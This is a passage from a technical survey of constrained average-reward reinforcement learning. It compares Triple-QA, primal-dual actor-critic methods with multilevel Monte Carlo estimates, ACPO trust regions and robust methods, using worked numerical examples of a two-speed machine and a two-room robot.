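which is the same as requiring that the margin $\varepsilon$ be at most $\delta/2$. For the machine, $SA=4$, $\delta=0.1$, and $\kappa=1$ if the best policy is the even one. The answer also depends on $\iota$, which is $8\log(\sqrt2\,T)$ in the pseudocode and $32\log(\sqrt2\,T)$ in the theorem. The smaller value requires $1.7\times10^{23}$ steps and the larger one $1.4\times10^{25}$. At a million steps per second, even the smaller number would take about five billion years. Triple-Q's condition is harsher still. In ten-step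 episodes, with a margin of one hot step per episode, it calls for about $10^{54}$ episodes.

The regret bound is also weak at the smallest permitted $T$, where $\varepsilon/\delta$ is exactly one half. The tightening part of the bound alone then allows a loss of 0.5 per step, while always running the machine slow loses only 0.125 per step.

At a million steps, the prescribed settings don't work for the machine. With the smaller $\iota$, the margin is about 19. The learner would have to reach an average utility of 19.8 when the maximum is 1, so the tightened problem has no solution. If the tables were accurate, the result would at least be safe, because the first frame would raise the multiplier to about 1.95 and the machine would run slow from then on.

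But the bonuses are too large for the tables to become accurate. Even if the learner took the same action in the same state for a whole frame, the bonus after 10,000 visits would still be 1.06. A table entry of 10 can fall only if $r+0.9\times10+b$ is below 10, which requires $r+b<1$. Every entry would therefore stay at 10 throughout the run. The two speeds would tie at every step, so the machine's behaviour would depend only on how the program breaks ties. If it picked the first action in its list and that action was "fast", the machine would have 300,000 more hot steps than the limit allows.

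The condition on $T$ is sufficient for the proof, but in practice the learner may succeed with far fewer steps. The sixth power also magnifies every loose constant, so replacing 18 with 9 would cut the required $T$ by a factor of about 64. A practitioner would choose much smaller bonuses and a margin below $\delta$, and would then have to rely on testing for evidence of safety.

Even with smaller constants, a run of a million steps can violate the limit. Suppose the tables were perfect from the start and the margin were 0.05, with the other settings as prescribed for a million steps. At $\gamma=0.9$, the best response switches from fast to slow when the multiplier passes 1.39, or $Z=13.9$. A fast frame raises $Z$ by 0.35, so the machine would run fast for the first 40 of the 100 frames. It would finish with about 92,000 more hot steps than the limit allows. With the same margin and perfect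 tables, the total violation would reach zero only in runs of about 300 million steps.

Changing the queue scale $\eta$ helps much more. With $\eta=1$, the initial fast period would last four frames. The machine would end the run about 36,000 hot steps below the limit and earn about 0.58 per step. Anyone adapting Triple-QA to a short run should therefore adjust how fast the multiplier changes, as well as the bonuses and the margin.

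### The experiments

Wei, Liu and Ying tested Triple-QA in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. The agent had to travel from a starting square to a destination as quickly as possible while limiting how often it hit obstacles. At each step, a random move replaced the agent's chosen move with probability 0.03. The agent earned a reward of 1 at the destination and small rewards based on distance at the other squares. Hitting an obstacle incurred a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost was 0.15.

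In results averaged over five trials, Triple-QA quickly learned a policy with high reward and a cost within the limit. The baseline, optimistic Q-learning, earned more reward but exceeded the limit. Because the baseline ignores cost, the comparison shows that the queue has the intended effect but not how well Triple-QA performs for a constrained method. The grid's transition probabilities are known, so a linear programme could have given the best achievable reward for comparison.

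The experiment does not test the theorem's settings either. If the agent had four moves per square, the prescribed margin for a million steps would be at least 190. The bonuses would also keep the tables at their starting values in any run of up to a million steps. The successful learner must have used smaller constants, unless the runs were much longer.

A supplement to the paper uses neural networks to extend Triple-QA to continuous states and actions. Triple-Q, the episodic algorithm on which Triple-QA is based, has a similar extension called Deep Triple-Q, which trains two value networks and a policy network and updates the queue every three episodes. In a navigation task with an expected-cost limit of 15 per episode, Deep Triple-Q learned a safe policy with high reward in about 0.45 million steps, compared with 4.5 million for WCSAC, a worst-case version of the soft actor-critic method.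 These results support the basic design, but Deep Triple-Q uses a discount factor of 0.99 and an update schedule unrelated to the theorem.

The work on Triple-Q also suggests freezing the two tables when learning ends and continuing to update the queue, instead of storing every past policy and mixing them. In a grid test that limited expected collisions to six per episode, this frozen version performed about as well as the full algorithm. It is a heuristic, because the frozen values correspond to the multipliers at the end of training and may be wrong for other multipliers.

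### The 2020 algorithm and the claims to be first

The earlier *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Bai, Aggarwal and Gattami, 2020) also combines Q-learning with a multiplier, but despite the title, it addresses a different problem. Its "long-term" constraints limit the expected total over an episode of $H$ steps, and the process restarts after each episode.

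At the start of each episode, their learner uses its tables to predict how far the policy will fall short of each constraint, and sets each multiplier in proportion to the predicted shortfall. Unlike a queue, the multipliers do not accumulate past violations. The learner chooses the first action at random, with probabilities from a small max-min problem between the policy and the multipliers. For the remaining steps, it takes the action with the largest combined value. Because the multipliers can change in every episode, the tables mix values from many multipliers. Triple-Q and Triple-QA use frames to avoid this.

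For any $p$ between 0 and 1/2, Bai, Aggarwal and Gattami state a regret of order $T^{1/2+p}$ and a violation of order $T^{1-p/2}$. At $p=1/3$, both are of order $T^{5/6}$, which matches Triple-QA's regret exponent. The violation guarantees are hard to rank because their 2020 bound covers only the excesses and grows with $T$, while Triple-QA's bound keeps the signed total at or below zero.

Triple-QA was tested on a simulated queue with room for five customers, where the controller chose the service rate and the arrival rate. Averaged over 100 runs, its results violated both constraints at first. After about 3,000 episodes, the constraint values fluctuated around their limits, and the reward was close to the optimum computed with a linear programme.

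Bai, Aggarwal and Gattami describe their bounds as the first regret results for long-term constraints with unknown transition probabilities. This is too broad, since the model-based bounds of Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta had appeared about three months earlier, but the claim is more plausible for model-free methods alone. The Triple-Q paper lists earlier model-free methods with guarantees and says that they all need simulators, which overlooks the 2020 algorithm of Bai and colleagues. That algorithm does not conflict with Triple-Q's narrower claim to be the first such method with zero violation. Neither of these episodic results undermines Triple-QA's claim for long-run averages.

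### Later Q-learning methods

Without constraints, Q-learning has since reached the better rate of $\sqrt T$. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *A Model-free Learning Algorithm …*, achieve this rate without assuming ergodicity, provided the learner has an increasingly accurate estimate of the best average reward. With a cost limit, the learner would need such an estimate for the reward $r-\lambda c$, and the value to be estimated would change whenever the multiplier $\lambda$ changed. According to *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024), a 2023 algorithm by Zhang and Xie was the first model-free method to reach $\sqrt T$ under the weakest possible assumption on the process, while simple extensions of Q-learning with exploration bonuses had reached only $T^{2/3}$.

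Jin, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Feasible Q-Learning for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, design a method for unconstrained problems that does not require knowing a constant such as $\kappa$ or any other problem parameter. They point out that earlier average-reward methods with sample-size guarantees needed the mixing time as an input, which is unknown to the learner. A constrained version would be useful because overestimating $\kappa$ enlarges both the bonus and the margin in Triple-QA.

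Most progress on constrained Q-learning has been in the episodic setting. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* improves on Triple-Q's rate by identifying a small set of good policies and mixing them. Wei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extends Triple-Q to rewards, costs and transition probabilities that drift over time. The new algorithms keep the rates of the stationary case when the learner knows how much total change to expect. An operator could use them for a machine that wears out, but only if the machine runs in episodes.

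For long-run average reward, *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Process with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) achieves $\sqrt T$ regret with constant violation in ergodic processes, using policy optimisation instead of Q-learning. Wei, Liu and Ying left open whether a model-free method could match the $\sqrt T$ rate. For tabular Q-learning with a limit on average cost, the best proven regret still appears to be $T^{5/6}$ as of late 2026.

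## Actor-critic methods for large state spaces

Triple-QA stores a number for every state and action, and learns about a state only by visiting it. Agnihotri and colleagues trained a simulated ant robot whose state consists of 32 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into only ten intervals would give $10^{32}$ states, and no run could visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

A parameterised policy $\pi_\theta$ replaces the table with a formula that has a fixed number of adjustable parameters $\theta$. The ant's policy is a neural network with about 4,500 weights that maps the 32 numbers to a distribution over movements. Each update to the weights changes the policy in many states. The agent can therefore act sensibly in states it has never visited, but correcting its behaviour in one dangerous state can also change its behaviour in others.

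### The gradient of a long-run average

Most methods for such policies are actor-critic methods. For a multiplier $\lambda$, the actor, which holds the policy, follows the gradient of the Lagrangian:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra reward, now and later, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of letting the policy choose, and $A_c(s,a)$ is the corresponding extra cost. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction to move $\theta$ to make action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The average is over the states and actions that occur under the current policy, so the agent can estimate it from its own experience without a model.

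With one parameter for the log-odds of running the two-speed machine fast, this is again $f(1-f)(0.5-0.4\lambda)$, where $f$ is the probability of running fast. The factor $f(1-f)$ makes a nearly deterministic policy slow to change. With a starting value of $f=0.999$, a multiplier of 2 and a step size of 0.1, bringing $f$ down to 0.5 takes about 34,000 updates. For most of that period, the machine is hot almost half the time.

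The natural gradient removes this delay. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix,

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\top}\big],$$

which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to each parameter. On the machine, $F=f(1-f)$, so the natural gradient is simply $0.5-0.4\lambda$. The same correction now takes about 230 updates. However, this is the same update that made the learner circle the solution in the earlier analysis of multipliers. The natural gradient speeds up the policy's response but does not damp the swings.

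For a network with a million parameters, $F$ has $10^{12}$ entries, too many to store and invert. The natural gradient is also the vector $\omega$ that minimises $\tfrac12\omega^\top F\omega-\omega^\top\nabla_\theta L$, so the learner can instead find it in small steps that use only sampled gradient vectors.

### What the critic contributes

On the machine, a fast step costs nothing extra at the time, because the heat comes one step later. The critic has to predict this delayed cost. A linear critic describes each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and estimates the bias as the weighted sum $\hat V_c(s)=\phi(s)^\top\zeta_c$. With $\eta_c$ for the estimated average cost, the temporal-difference error of a single step is

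$$c(s,a)-\eta_c+\hat V_c(s')-\hat V_c(s).$$

The average temporal-difference error for an action estimates that action's advantage. Under the even policy, the average cost is $\eta_c=0.2$, and the cost bias of hot is 1 higher than that of cool. Starting from cool, a step that makes the machine hot has an error of 0.8, and a step that leaves it cool has an error of −0.2. The errors average 0.3 for fast steps and −0.1 for slow ones, which gives the correct difference of 0.4 between the two advantages.

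Many of these methods keep separate critics for reward and cost. When the multiplier changes, the learner combines the two estimates with a new weight without relearning either.

### Errors that longer training cannot remove

Suppose the critic's only feature is a sensor reading unrelated to heat. The critic then predicts the same future cost after every step, whether the machine runs fast or slow, and the natural gradient becomes 0.5 whatever the multiplier is. The learner runs the machine fast more and more often, and the multiplier rises to its cap. The machine ends up hot about half the time, and more data would not fix this.

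Convergence proofs use two constants to measure such limitations. The critic error $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is the largest mean squared error over all policies in the class when the critic uses the best feature weights for each policy. In this example it is 0.25. The policy error $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ measures how poorly a change in the policy parameters can reproduce the advantages on the states and actions that the best policy visits. It would be large for a wireless sensor whose policy receives the queue length but not the condition of the channel, because the policy can't wait for a good channel.

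Both constants enter the bounds on reward and cost as square roots. A mean squared error of 0.0001 therefore adds 0.01 per step, ignoring constant factors, or 10,000 units of cost over a million steps. Total violation can still grow in proportion to $T$ when a paper gives a bound of "$\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ up to approximation errors".

### The first rate, and why it was slow

In *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs*, Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) gave the first regret and violation bounds for general parameterised policies in average-reward CMDPs. Both bounds are $\tilde O(T^{4/5})$, or about 0.06 per step after a million steps, ignoring constants. They measure violation as the signed total of the costs the system incurs.

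Strong duality can fail for a restricted policy class, as it did for the controller limited to four deterministic policies, so Bai and colleagues bound the constraint violation separately. The multiplier's step size is critical in their analysis because a small step reduces regret but lets more violation build up.

Their algorithm uses the ordinary gradient and divides the run into epochs of

$$16\,t_{\text{hit}}\,t_{\text{mix}}\,T^{\xi}(\log T)^2$$

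steps, where $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time, $\xi$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the hitting time $t_{\text{hit}}$ is one divided by the smallest long-run share of time in any state. The learner must know both times. For the machine at constant speeds, $t_{\text{hit}}=10$ and $t_{\text{mix}}=1$. Even without the factor $T^{\xi}$, an epoch lasts about 30,000 steps, so a run of a million steps allows at most 32 policy updates.

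The hitting time also makes the time between updates grow with the number of states, even though the policy no longer needs a table. To estimate an advantage, the algorithm searches its record for separate stretches that begin in the same state. With a million states, at least one state accounts for no more than a millionth of the time steps in the long run, so $t_{\text{hit}}$ is at least a million.

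### A natural actor-critic, step by step

*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, by Yang Xu and colleagues, replaces the search for repeated states with a linear critic and the ordinary gradient with the natural one. Written for a cost limit $d$, each epoch of the outer loop has four steps:

1. The learner follows the current policy for $H$ short runs. After each run, it adjusts its estimates of the average reward $\eta_r$, the average cost $\eta_c$ and the critics' feature weights.
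2. It makes another $H$ short runs with the same policy. From the temporal-difference errors, it estimates one natural gradient for reward, $\omega_r$, and one for cost, $\omega_c$.
3. It updates the policy by $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha(\omega_r-\lambda\omega_c)$.
4. It updates the multiplier by $\lambda\leftarrow\min\{2/\delta,\ \max\{0,\ \lambda+\beta(\eta_c-d)\}\}$.

Each run starts in the state where the last one ended, so the method needs neither resets nor a simulator. The cap in step 4 again requires a lower bound on the Slater constant $\delta$.

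The step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both $1/\sqrt T$. The number of runs $H$ is roughly the square of the mixing time, up to logarithmic factors, and grows at most logarithmically with $T$. The learner therefore makes nearly $T$ policy updates, each based on very rough estimates. Comparable methods without constraints use about $\sqrt T$ updates and $\sqrt T$ runs for each.

Rough estimates are enough because of how errors enter the proof. Over $K$ epochs, the average shortfall in the Lagrangian is at most of order

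$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}\;+\;\text{bias of }\omega\;+\;\alpha\cdot\text{mean square of }\omega\;+\;\frac{1}{\alpha K}.$$

Random noise in the natural gradient $\omega$ appears only in the term scaled by $\alpha$, which is 0.001 for a million steps, while systematic error is not scaled down. The learner can therefore tolerate very noisy estimates if they are right on average.

### Random run lengths

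A short run gives a biased estimate of a long-run average because the result depends on the starting state. Suppose the machine runs fast when hot and slow when cool. In the long run it is hot 1/6 of the time, but a ten-step run that starts hot overestimates this fraction by 0.139 on average. A run of 1,024 steps reduces the overestimate to 0.0014 but takes about a hundred times as long.

Multilevel Monte Carlo achieves the smaller error with short runs on average. The learner tosses a coin until it comes up heads and calls the number of tosses $P$, so that $P=j$ has probability $2^{-j}$. If $2^P$ is at most the cap of 1,024, it runs the policy for $2^P$ steps. Otherwise it takes a single step. With $g_j$ for the average over the first $2^j$ steps, the estimate is

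$$\hat g=\begin{cases}g_0+2^{P}\,(g_P-g_{P-1}) & \text{if } 2^P\le 1{,}024,\\ g_0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The correction from level $j$ occurs with probability $2^{-j}$ and has weight $2^j$, so the two factors cancel when we average over the coin tosses:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\mathbb{E}\Big[g_0+\sum_{j=1}^{10}(g_j-g_{j-1})\Big]=\mathbb{E}[g_{10}].$$

All the intermediate averages cancel too, which leaves the expected value of a 1,024-step average. The average run length is

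$$\sum_{j=1}^{10}2^{-j}\cdot 2^{j}+2^{-10}\cdot 1\approx 10 .$$

Half of all runs last two steps, and about one in a thousand lasts 1,024.

| Estimate of the hot share, from a hot start | Average steps | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, 10 steps | 10 | 0.139 |
| Plain average, 1,024 steps | 1,024 | 0.0014 |
| Multilevel estimate, cap of 1,024 | 10 | 0.0014 |

The drawback is a much larger variance. Suppose that in an eight-step run, two of the first four steps are hot, including the first, and the last four are cool. The estimate of the hot share is then $1+8(0.25-0.5)=-1$, but a share cannot be negative.

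If the steps are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, each of the ten levels adds $\sigma^2$ to the multilevel estimate's variance. After allowing for the overlap with $g_0$, the total is about $9\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2/10$ for a plain ten-step average. Under the even policy, the standard deviation is about 1.2 for the multilevel estimate and 0.13 for the plain average. In general, Xu and colleagues show that the variance is of order $\sigma^2\tau\log T_{\max}$ and the squared bias is of order $\sigma^2\tau/T_{\max}$, where $\tau$ is the mixing time and $T_{\max}$ is the cap.

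Matching the noise of a ten-step average would take about 90 multilevel estimates, or 900 steps. The method suits this algorithm because noise averages out over many small updates, whereas a systematic error would push every update in the same direction.

### What the rate guarantees

With a known mixing time, Xu and colleagues bound the average shortfall in reward and the average violation by

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt T}\right)+O\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}}\big).$$

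The dependence on $T$ is the best possible. If the mixing time $\tau$ is unknown, the learner sets $H=T^{\epsilon}$ for a small $\epsilon$, and the first term becomes $T^{-(1/2-\epsilon)}$. This result requires $T$ to be at least about $\tau^{2/\epsilon}$, which is $10^{20}$ steps for $\tau=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. Choosing $\epsilon=0.25$ reduces this to $10^8$ steps, but the rate slows to $T^{-1/4}$. Even a crude upper bound on the mixing time is therefore worth using.

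The violation here is signed and measures the expected average cost of all the policies used during learning, not of the last policy alone. It never reaches zero because the approximation errors remain. Tightening the limit could offset these errors, but the designer would have to know their size, and the margin could not exceed $\delta$. On the machine, ignoring constants, a critic error of 0.01 would use up the whole margin of 0.1.

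The proof also assumes that the Fisher matrix stays above a positive constant $\mu$. On the machine, $\mu=0.1$ keeps $f$ between about 0.11 and 0.89, which rules out the safest policy, always running slow. The prescribed step size within an epoch then requires more than 600,000 runs for each natural-gradient estimate, even with the cap at 1,024. As with Triple-QA, a practitioner would use far fewer runs and give up the guarantee.

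### Start-up phases and cycles

Ergodicity rules out states that a policy leaves for good, such as those in a start-up phase. *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization* (Satheesh and Aggarwal, 2026) allows such transient states, provided that each policy has only one group of recurring states.

Their analysis also covers processes that cycle. If a machine alternated strictly between hot and cool, its state at every later step would depend on its starting state, so it would have no finite mixing time. Yet any two consecutive steps would give the exact fraction of time it spends hot. Satheesh and Aggarwal therefore replace the mixing time with the expected time to reach a typical recurring state, and prove that multilevel estimates still work.

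Transient states make the critic's estimation harder because each policy can have a different set of them. At the start of every epoch, the new algorithm follows the policy for a burn-in period before collecting data for its estimates. Earlier work without constraints used a burn-in of about $\sqrt T$ steps, which allows at most $\sqrt T$ updates. The constrained method needs nearly $T$ updates, and Satheesh and Aggarwal prove that a burn-in proportional to $\log T$ is enough. If the process takes at most five steps on average to reach its recurrent states, their formula gives a burn-in of about 400 steps for a run of a million. The designer needs an upper bound on that expected time, but not on the mixing time.

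The resulting regret and cumulative violation are $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ up to approximation errors. If different starting states or actions can lead to separate recurring groups of states, as in the two-room example, the gradient changes. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) derives a second gradient term for choices in transient states. This term vanishes in the unichain case.

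### Neural critics

A linear critic needs someone to choose good features, while a neural critic can learn them in practice but has a less developed theory. *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic* (Satheesh, Barman et al., 2026) proves rates of $\tilde O(T^{-1/4})$ for reward and constraint violation, up to approximation errors, without requiring knowledge of the mixing time. The proof uses neural tangent kernel theory, which treats a very wide network as almost linear while its weights stay close to their random starting values.

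Naskar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, explain why the rate had not improved beyond $T^{-1/4}$. Keeping the weights near their starting values adds a systematic error, and the available bound on this error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt H$ after $H$ rounds of critic training. The error from making only $K$ policy updates is of order $1/\sqrt K$. With about $T=KH$ steps in total, the best compromise is $K=H=\sqrt T$, which makes both errors of order $T^{-1/4}$.

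They address this by applying the multilevel method a second time, to the length of training. Most critics train briefly and a few train for very long, and the same weighting gives their average the same bias as the longest run. For $T=10^6$, with the unspecified constants set to 1, the shortest training run is 56 rounds and the longest is about 918,000, but the average length is only 784. Naskar and Aggarwal prove a rate of $\tilde O(T^{-1/2})$ up to approximation errors, with high probability over the network's starting weights. They bound the same signed, expected violation as Xu and colleagues do.

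The hidden logarithmic factors are large. Each training round takes about 19 steps on average, so one critic estimate takes about 15,000 steps. A million policy updates would then take more than 15 billion steps rather than a million. The theorem also sets the network's width equal to the length of the longest training run, so each layer would have about a million units and each matrix between hidden layers about $10^{12}$ weights. The result removes a theoretical obstacle, but a network this large is impractical to train.

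| Method | Average error after $T$ steps | Violation measured | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2024 | $T^{-1/5}$ | Signed, from incurred costs | Ergodic, known mixing and hitting times |
| Xu and colleagues | $T^{-1/2}$ | Signed, from expected policy costs | Ergodic, known mixing time, linear critic |
| Satheesh and Aggarwal | $T^{-1/2}$ | Cumulative | Unichain |
| Satheesh, Barman and colleagues | $T^{-1/4}$ | Cumulative | Neural critic |
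| Naskar and Aggarwal | $T^{-1/2}$ | Signed, from expected policy costs | Ergodic, very wide neural critic |

None of these methods guarantees zero violation.

### Trust regions instead of a learned multiplier

Before each update, *ACPO* (Average-Constrained Policy Optimization) estimates how changing the policy would affect the average reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and stay inside a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy in which the predictions should be accurate. It does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next.

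The predictions use the states that the current policy visits, but the new policy will visit different ones. Suppose the operator always runs the machine slow and considers running it fast when it is hot. The machine is currently hot on 10% of steps, and running it fast when hot raises the chance that it is hot on the next step by 0.4, so the predicted share of hot steps is $0.1+0.1\times0.4=0.14$. The true share is 0.167, because the machine is hot more often under the new policy and therefore runs fast more often than the prediction assumes. A trust region prevents such large changes in policy.

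With gradients $g$ for reward and $a$ for cost, *ACPO* approximates the problem as

$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)-d+a^\top x\le0,\qquad \tfrac12x^\top F x\le\rho ,$$

where $x$ is the change in the parameters and $\rho$ the size of the trust region. The solution has multipliers of its own, but the algorithm computes them afresh for each update, so past violations leave no accumulated penalty. If no change in the region satisfies the cost constraint, the algorithm takes a recovery step that lowers the cost, optionally combined with a step that lowers the reward.

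With exact estimates and $\rho=10^{-4}$, the machine's learner would take nine updates to go from $f=0.2$ to $f=0.25$ and then stop. Starting from $f=0.5$, it would reach the limit after about 37 recovery steps. Neither case produces the swings seen with a learned multiplier.

Agnihotri and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound on how far one update can exceed the limit. The bound relies on a lemma that the stationary distribution changes by at most $(1-e)^{-1/2}$ times the average change in the policy, where $e$ is the largest eigenvalue below 1 of the transition matrix, over all policies. This factor is too small for slow processes. Suppose a furnace switches between hot and cool with probability 0.01 per step, so $e=0.98$. When the furnace is cool, a new policy has a 0.01 probability of choosing an action that is certain to heat it. The long-run share of time spent hot rises from 0.5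 to about 0.67, but the lemma's bound on the change is only 0.035. A factor of $1/(1-e)$ would give a bound of 0.25, which is large enough here. The trust region is still a sensible precaution, but the published bound should not serve as a safety guarantee for a slowly mixing system.

The case for *ACPO* is therefore mainly experimental. Agnihotri and colleagues compared it with other algorithms on simulated movement and traffic tasks, with five training runs each. In Point-Gather, where a point robot collects objects, ACPO earned 52.5% more average reward than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and 36.1% more than its close variant PCPO. In Ant-Gather, the gains were 41.1% over CPO and 61.5% over PCPO. Both CPO and PCPO used a discount factor of 0.999.

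*ACPO* stayed close to the limit in the simpler Gather tasks but violated it more in Grid and Bottleneck, the two tasks with the largest states. Two algorithms with a learned multiplier did worse, earning the least reward in several tasks while still breaking the limit. Tuning may explain part of that gap, because such methods depend heavily on the multiplier's step size.

The evaluation also made each policy deterministic, so the measured cost can differ from that of the random policy used during training. On the machine, for example, replacing the even policy with its most likely action would mean always running slow, which would halve the hot share.

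### Staying within the limit when the model is wrong

A policy trained in a simulator may exceed the limit when run on the real system. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) requires the policy to meet the limit under every transition model in a set around the simulator's model.

In one such set, an adversary chooses the next state on a share $R$ of steps. With $R=0.1$, the machine's worst-case hot share is $0.9(0.1+0.4f)+0.1=0.19+0.36f$. To meet the limit, the operator must then run fast on fewer than 3% of steps, which lowers the reward from 0.625 to about 0.514. If $R$ is above about 0.11, no policy meets the limit.

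Multipliers are unreliable here because each policy can have a different worst-case model. Averaging two policies' occupancy measures no longer has to give the worst-case measure of any policy, so the argument for strong duality breaks down. The algorithm works on the policy alone and minimises

$$\max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{\Lambda},\ \max_i\big(J_i(\pi)-d_i+\zeta\big)\Big\},$$

where $J_0$ is the worst-case value of the main cost to be minimised, $J_i$ is the worst-case average of constraint $i$, and $\zeta$ is an optional margin. The constant $\Lambda$ is large and fixed. Each update works on whichever term is largest, so a serious violation takes priority over the main cost.

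For the original machine, with $J_0$ equal to one minus the reward, a target error of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and no margin, the prescribed $\Lambda$ is 40. The minimum is at $f\approx0.273$, where the hot share is about 0.209. The result is a single policy that slightly exceeds the limit. In general, the guarantee allows a worst-case violation of up to $\varepsilon$, so it does not ensure zero violation either.

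The method needs $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-6})$ samples, or $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ under a slackness assumption. This assumption is much stronger than Slater's condition because it requires the best policy itself to satisfy every constraint with a margin of $\zeta$. The machine's best policy uses all of the permitted heat, so only the $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-6})$ bound applies. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that means a million samples instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants. The algorithm also samples next states for every state-action pair, so as published it needs a simulator and a small state space.

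### Choosing between them

For robots and other systems with large state spaces, *ACPO* is the more practical starting point, especially if the first policy is already safe and every intermediate policy should stay near the limit. It needs a good estimate of the average cost before each update, which takes long runs if the process mixes slowly. A learned multiplier can work with noisier estimates because it adds up many small corrections, and it suits budget constraints, where later savings can make up for early excess. For these constraints, the natural actor-critic of Xu and colleagues is the best-supported choice if good features are available and the mixing time is roughly known.

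The robust method is preferable when the states are few enough to list and the main danger is a mismatch between the simulator and the real system. In a larger system, a designer can approximate it by training with a tighter limit. On the machine, an ordinary learner with a limit of 0.111 finds the same policy as the robust problem with $R=0.1$. This exact match depends on the machine's simple dynamics. In a system where one bad transition makes others more likely, the designer would have to find how much to tighten the limit by testing policies under altered dynamics.

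## Learning when a policy can get stuck in part of the state space

Triple-QA and most of the actor-critic methods assume that every policy keeps visiting every state. A robot that can stay still violates this assumption, because a policy that never moves keeps it in one place forever. The learner can still get the robot moving again by changing the policy. But a policy's average cost may depend on where the robot starts, and the linear programme used to find the best policy can return a policy that does nothing useful.

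### Four kinds of process

Picture two rooms joined by a door, with the robot's location as the state. The way the door works decides which of four standard classes the process belongs to:

| The door | Class | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Wind blows the robot through in both directions, whatever it does | Ergodic | Under every policy, every state recurs and the start is eventually forgotten |
| The wind blows in one direction only | Unichain | Every deterministic stationary policy has a single group of recurring states |
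| The robot decides whether to go through | Weakly communicating | Some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that die out under every policy |
| The robot decides, and the door locks behind it | Multichain | No restriction |

Each class includes the ones above it. Aggarwal and colleagues describe weakly communicating processes as the largest class in which one can hope for a learning guarantee that covers every problem. To see why, suppose two unmarked doors both lock behind the robot, and only one leads to a room with any reward. A learner that picks the wrong door loses reward at every later step, and it could not have observed anything beforehand that would have helped it choose.

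### What breaks without ergodicity

Suppose the robot moves between a charging dock and a workshop. At each step it either stays put or moves to the other place. Staying in the workshop earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0. Every action has a cost of 1 except staying at the dock, which has a cost of 0. The limit on average cost is 0.5, so the robot must spend at least half its steps staying at the dock. It starts at the dock. This problem is a version of one that Yu, Baek and Lee adapted from Mannor and Tsitsiklis.

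The policy that never moves has an average cost of 0 if the robot starts at the dock and 1 if it starts in the workshop. A tester who always started the robot at the dock would approve this policy, even though it exceeds the limit by the largest possible amount when the robot starts in the workshop.

The occupancy measures that stationary policies can achieve no longer form a convex set either. From the dock, one stationary policy rests forever, and another goes to the workshop and works forever. At the midpoint of their occupancy measures, the robot would rest half the time, work half the time and spend no time moving. No stationary policy can produce this, because a robot that keeps both resting and working has to keep moving between the dock and the workshop.

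The midpoint nevertheless satisfies all the balance equations, because departures and arrivals are both zero. A solver would return it as the optimum, with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5. Dividing each share by the total for its state gives the right policy in a unichain process, but here it gives the policy that never moves, which earns nothing when it starts from the dock.

In fact, no stationary policy is best. If the robot leaves the dock with probability $\varepsilon$ and leaves the workshop with probability $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, it rests exactly half the time and earns $\tfrac12-\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$:

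| $\varepsilon$ | Average reward | Average cost | Span of the cost bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.389 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.5 | 499 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | stuck at the dock |

The reward approaches 0.5 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but it is zero when $\varepsilon = 0$. A policy that changes over time earns 0.5. The robot rests for $n$ steps, works for $n$ steps, then increases $n$ by one and repeats, so the share of time it spends moving approaches zero. Hordijk and Kallenberg found that the general case can require policies that change over time, and this is true even of this tiny problem.

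The growing spans make learning harder, because regret bounds for these processes increase with the span of the comparison policy. Most methods therefore assume that a best stationary policy exists and that its average reward and cost are the same from every starting state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) cites a textbook theorem for this instead of assuming it, but the robot is a counterexample.

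### Strong duality still holds

Primal-dual methods rely on strong duality. In May 2026, Yu, Baek and Lee proved that it holds in every weakly communicating process with finitely many states and actions, one cost limit and at least one feasible stationary policy. In this setting, the best feasible reward is a supremum that policies may approach without reaching. The theorem does not need Slater's condition, but the bound of $1/\delta$ on the optimal multiplier still does.

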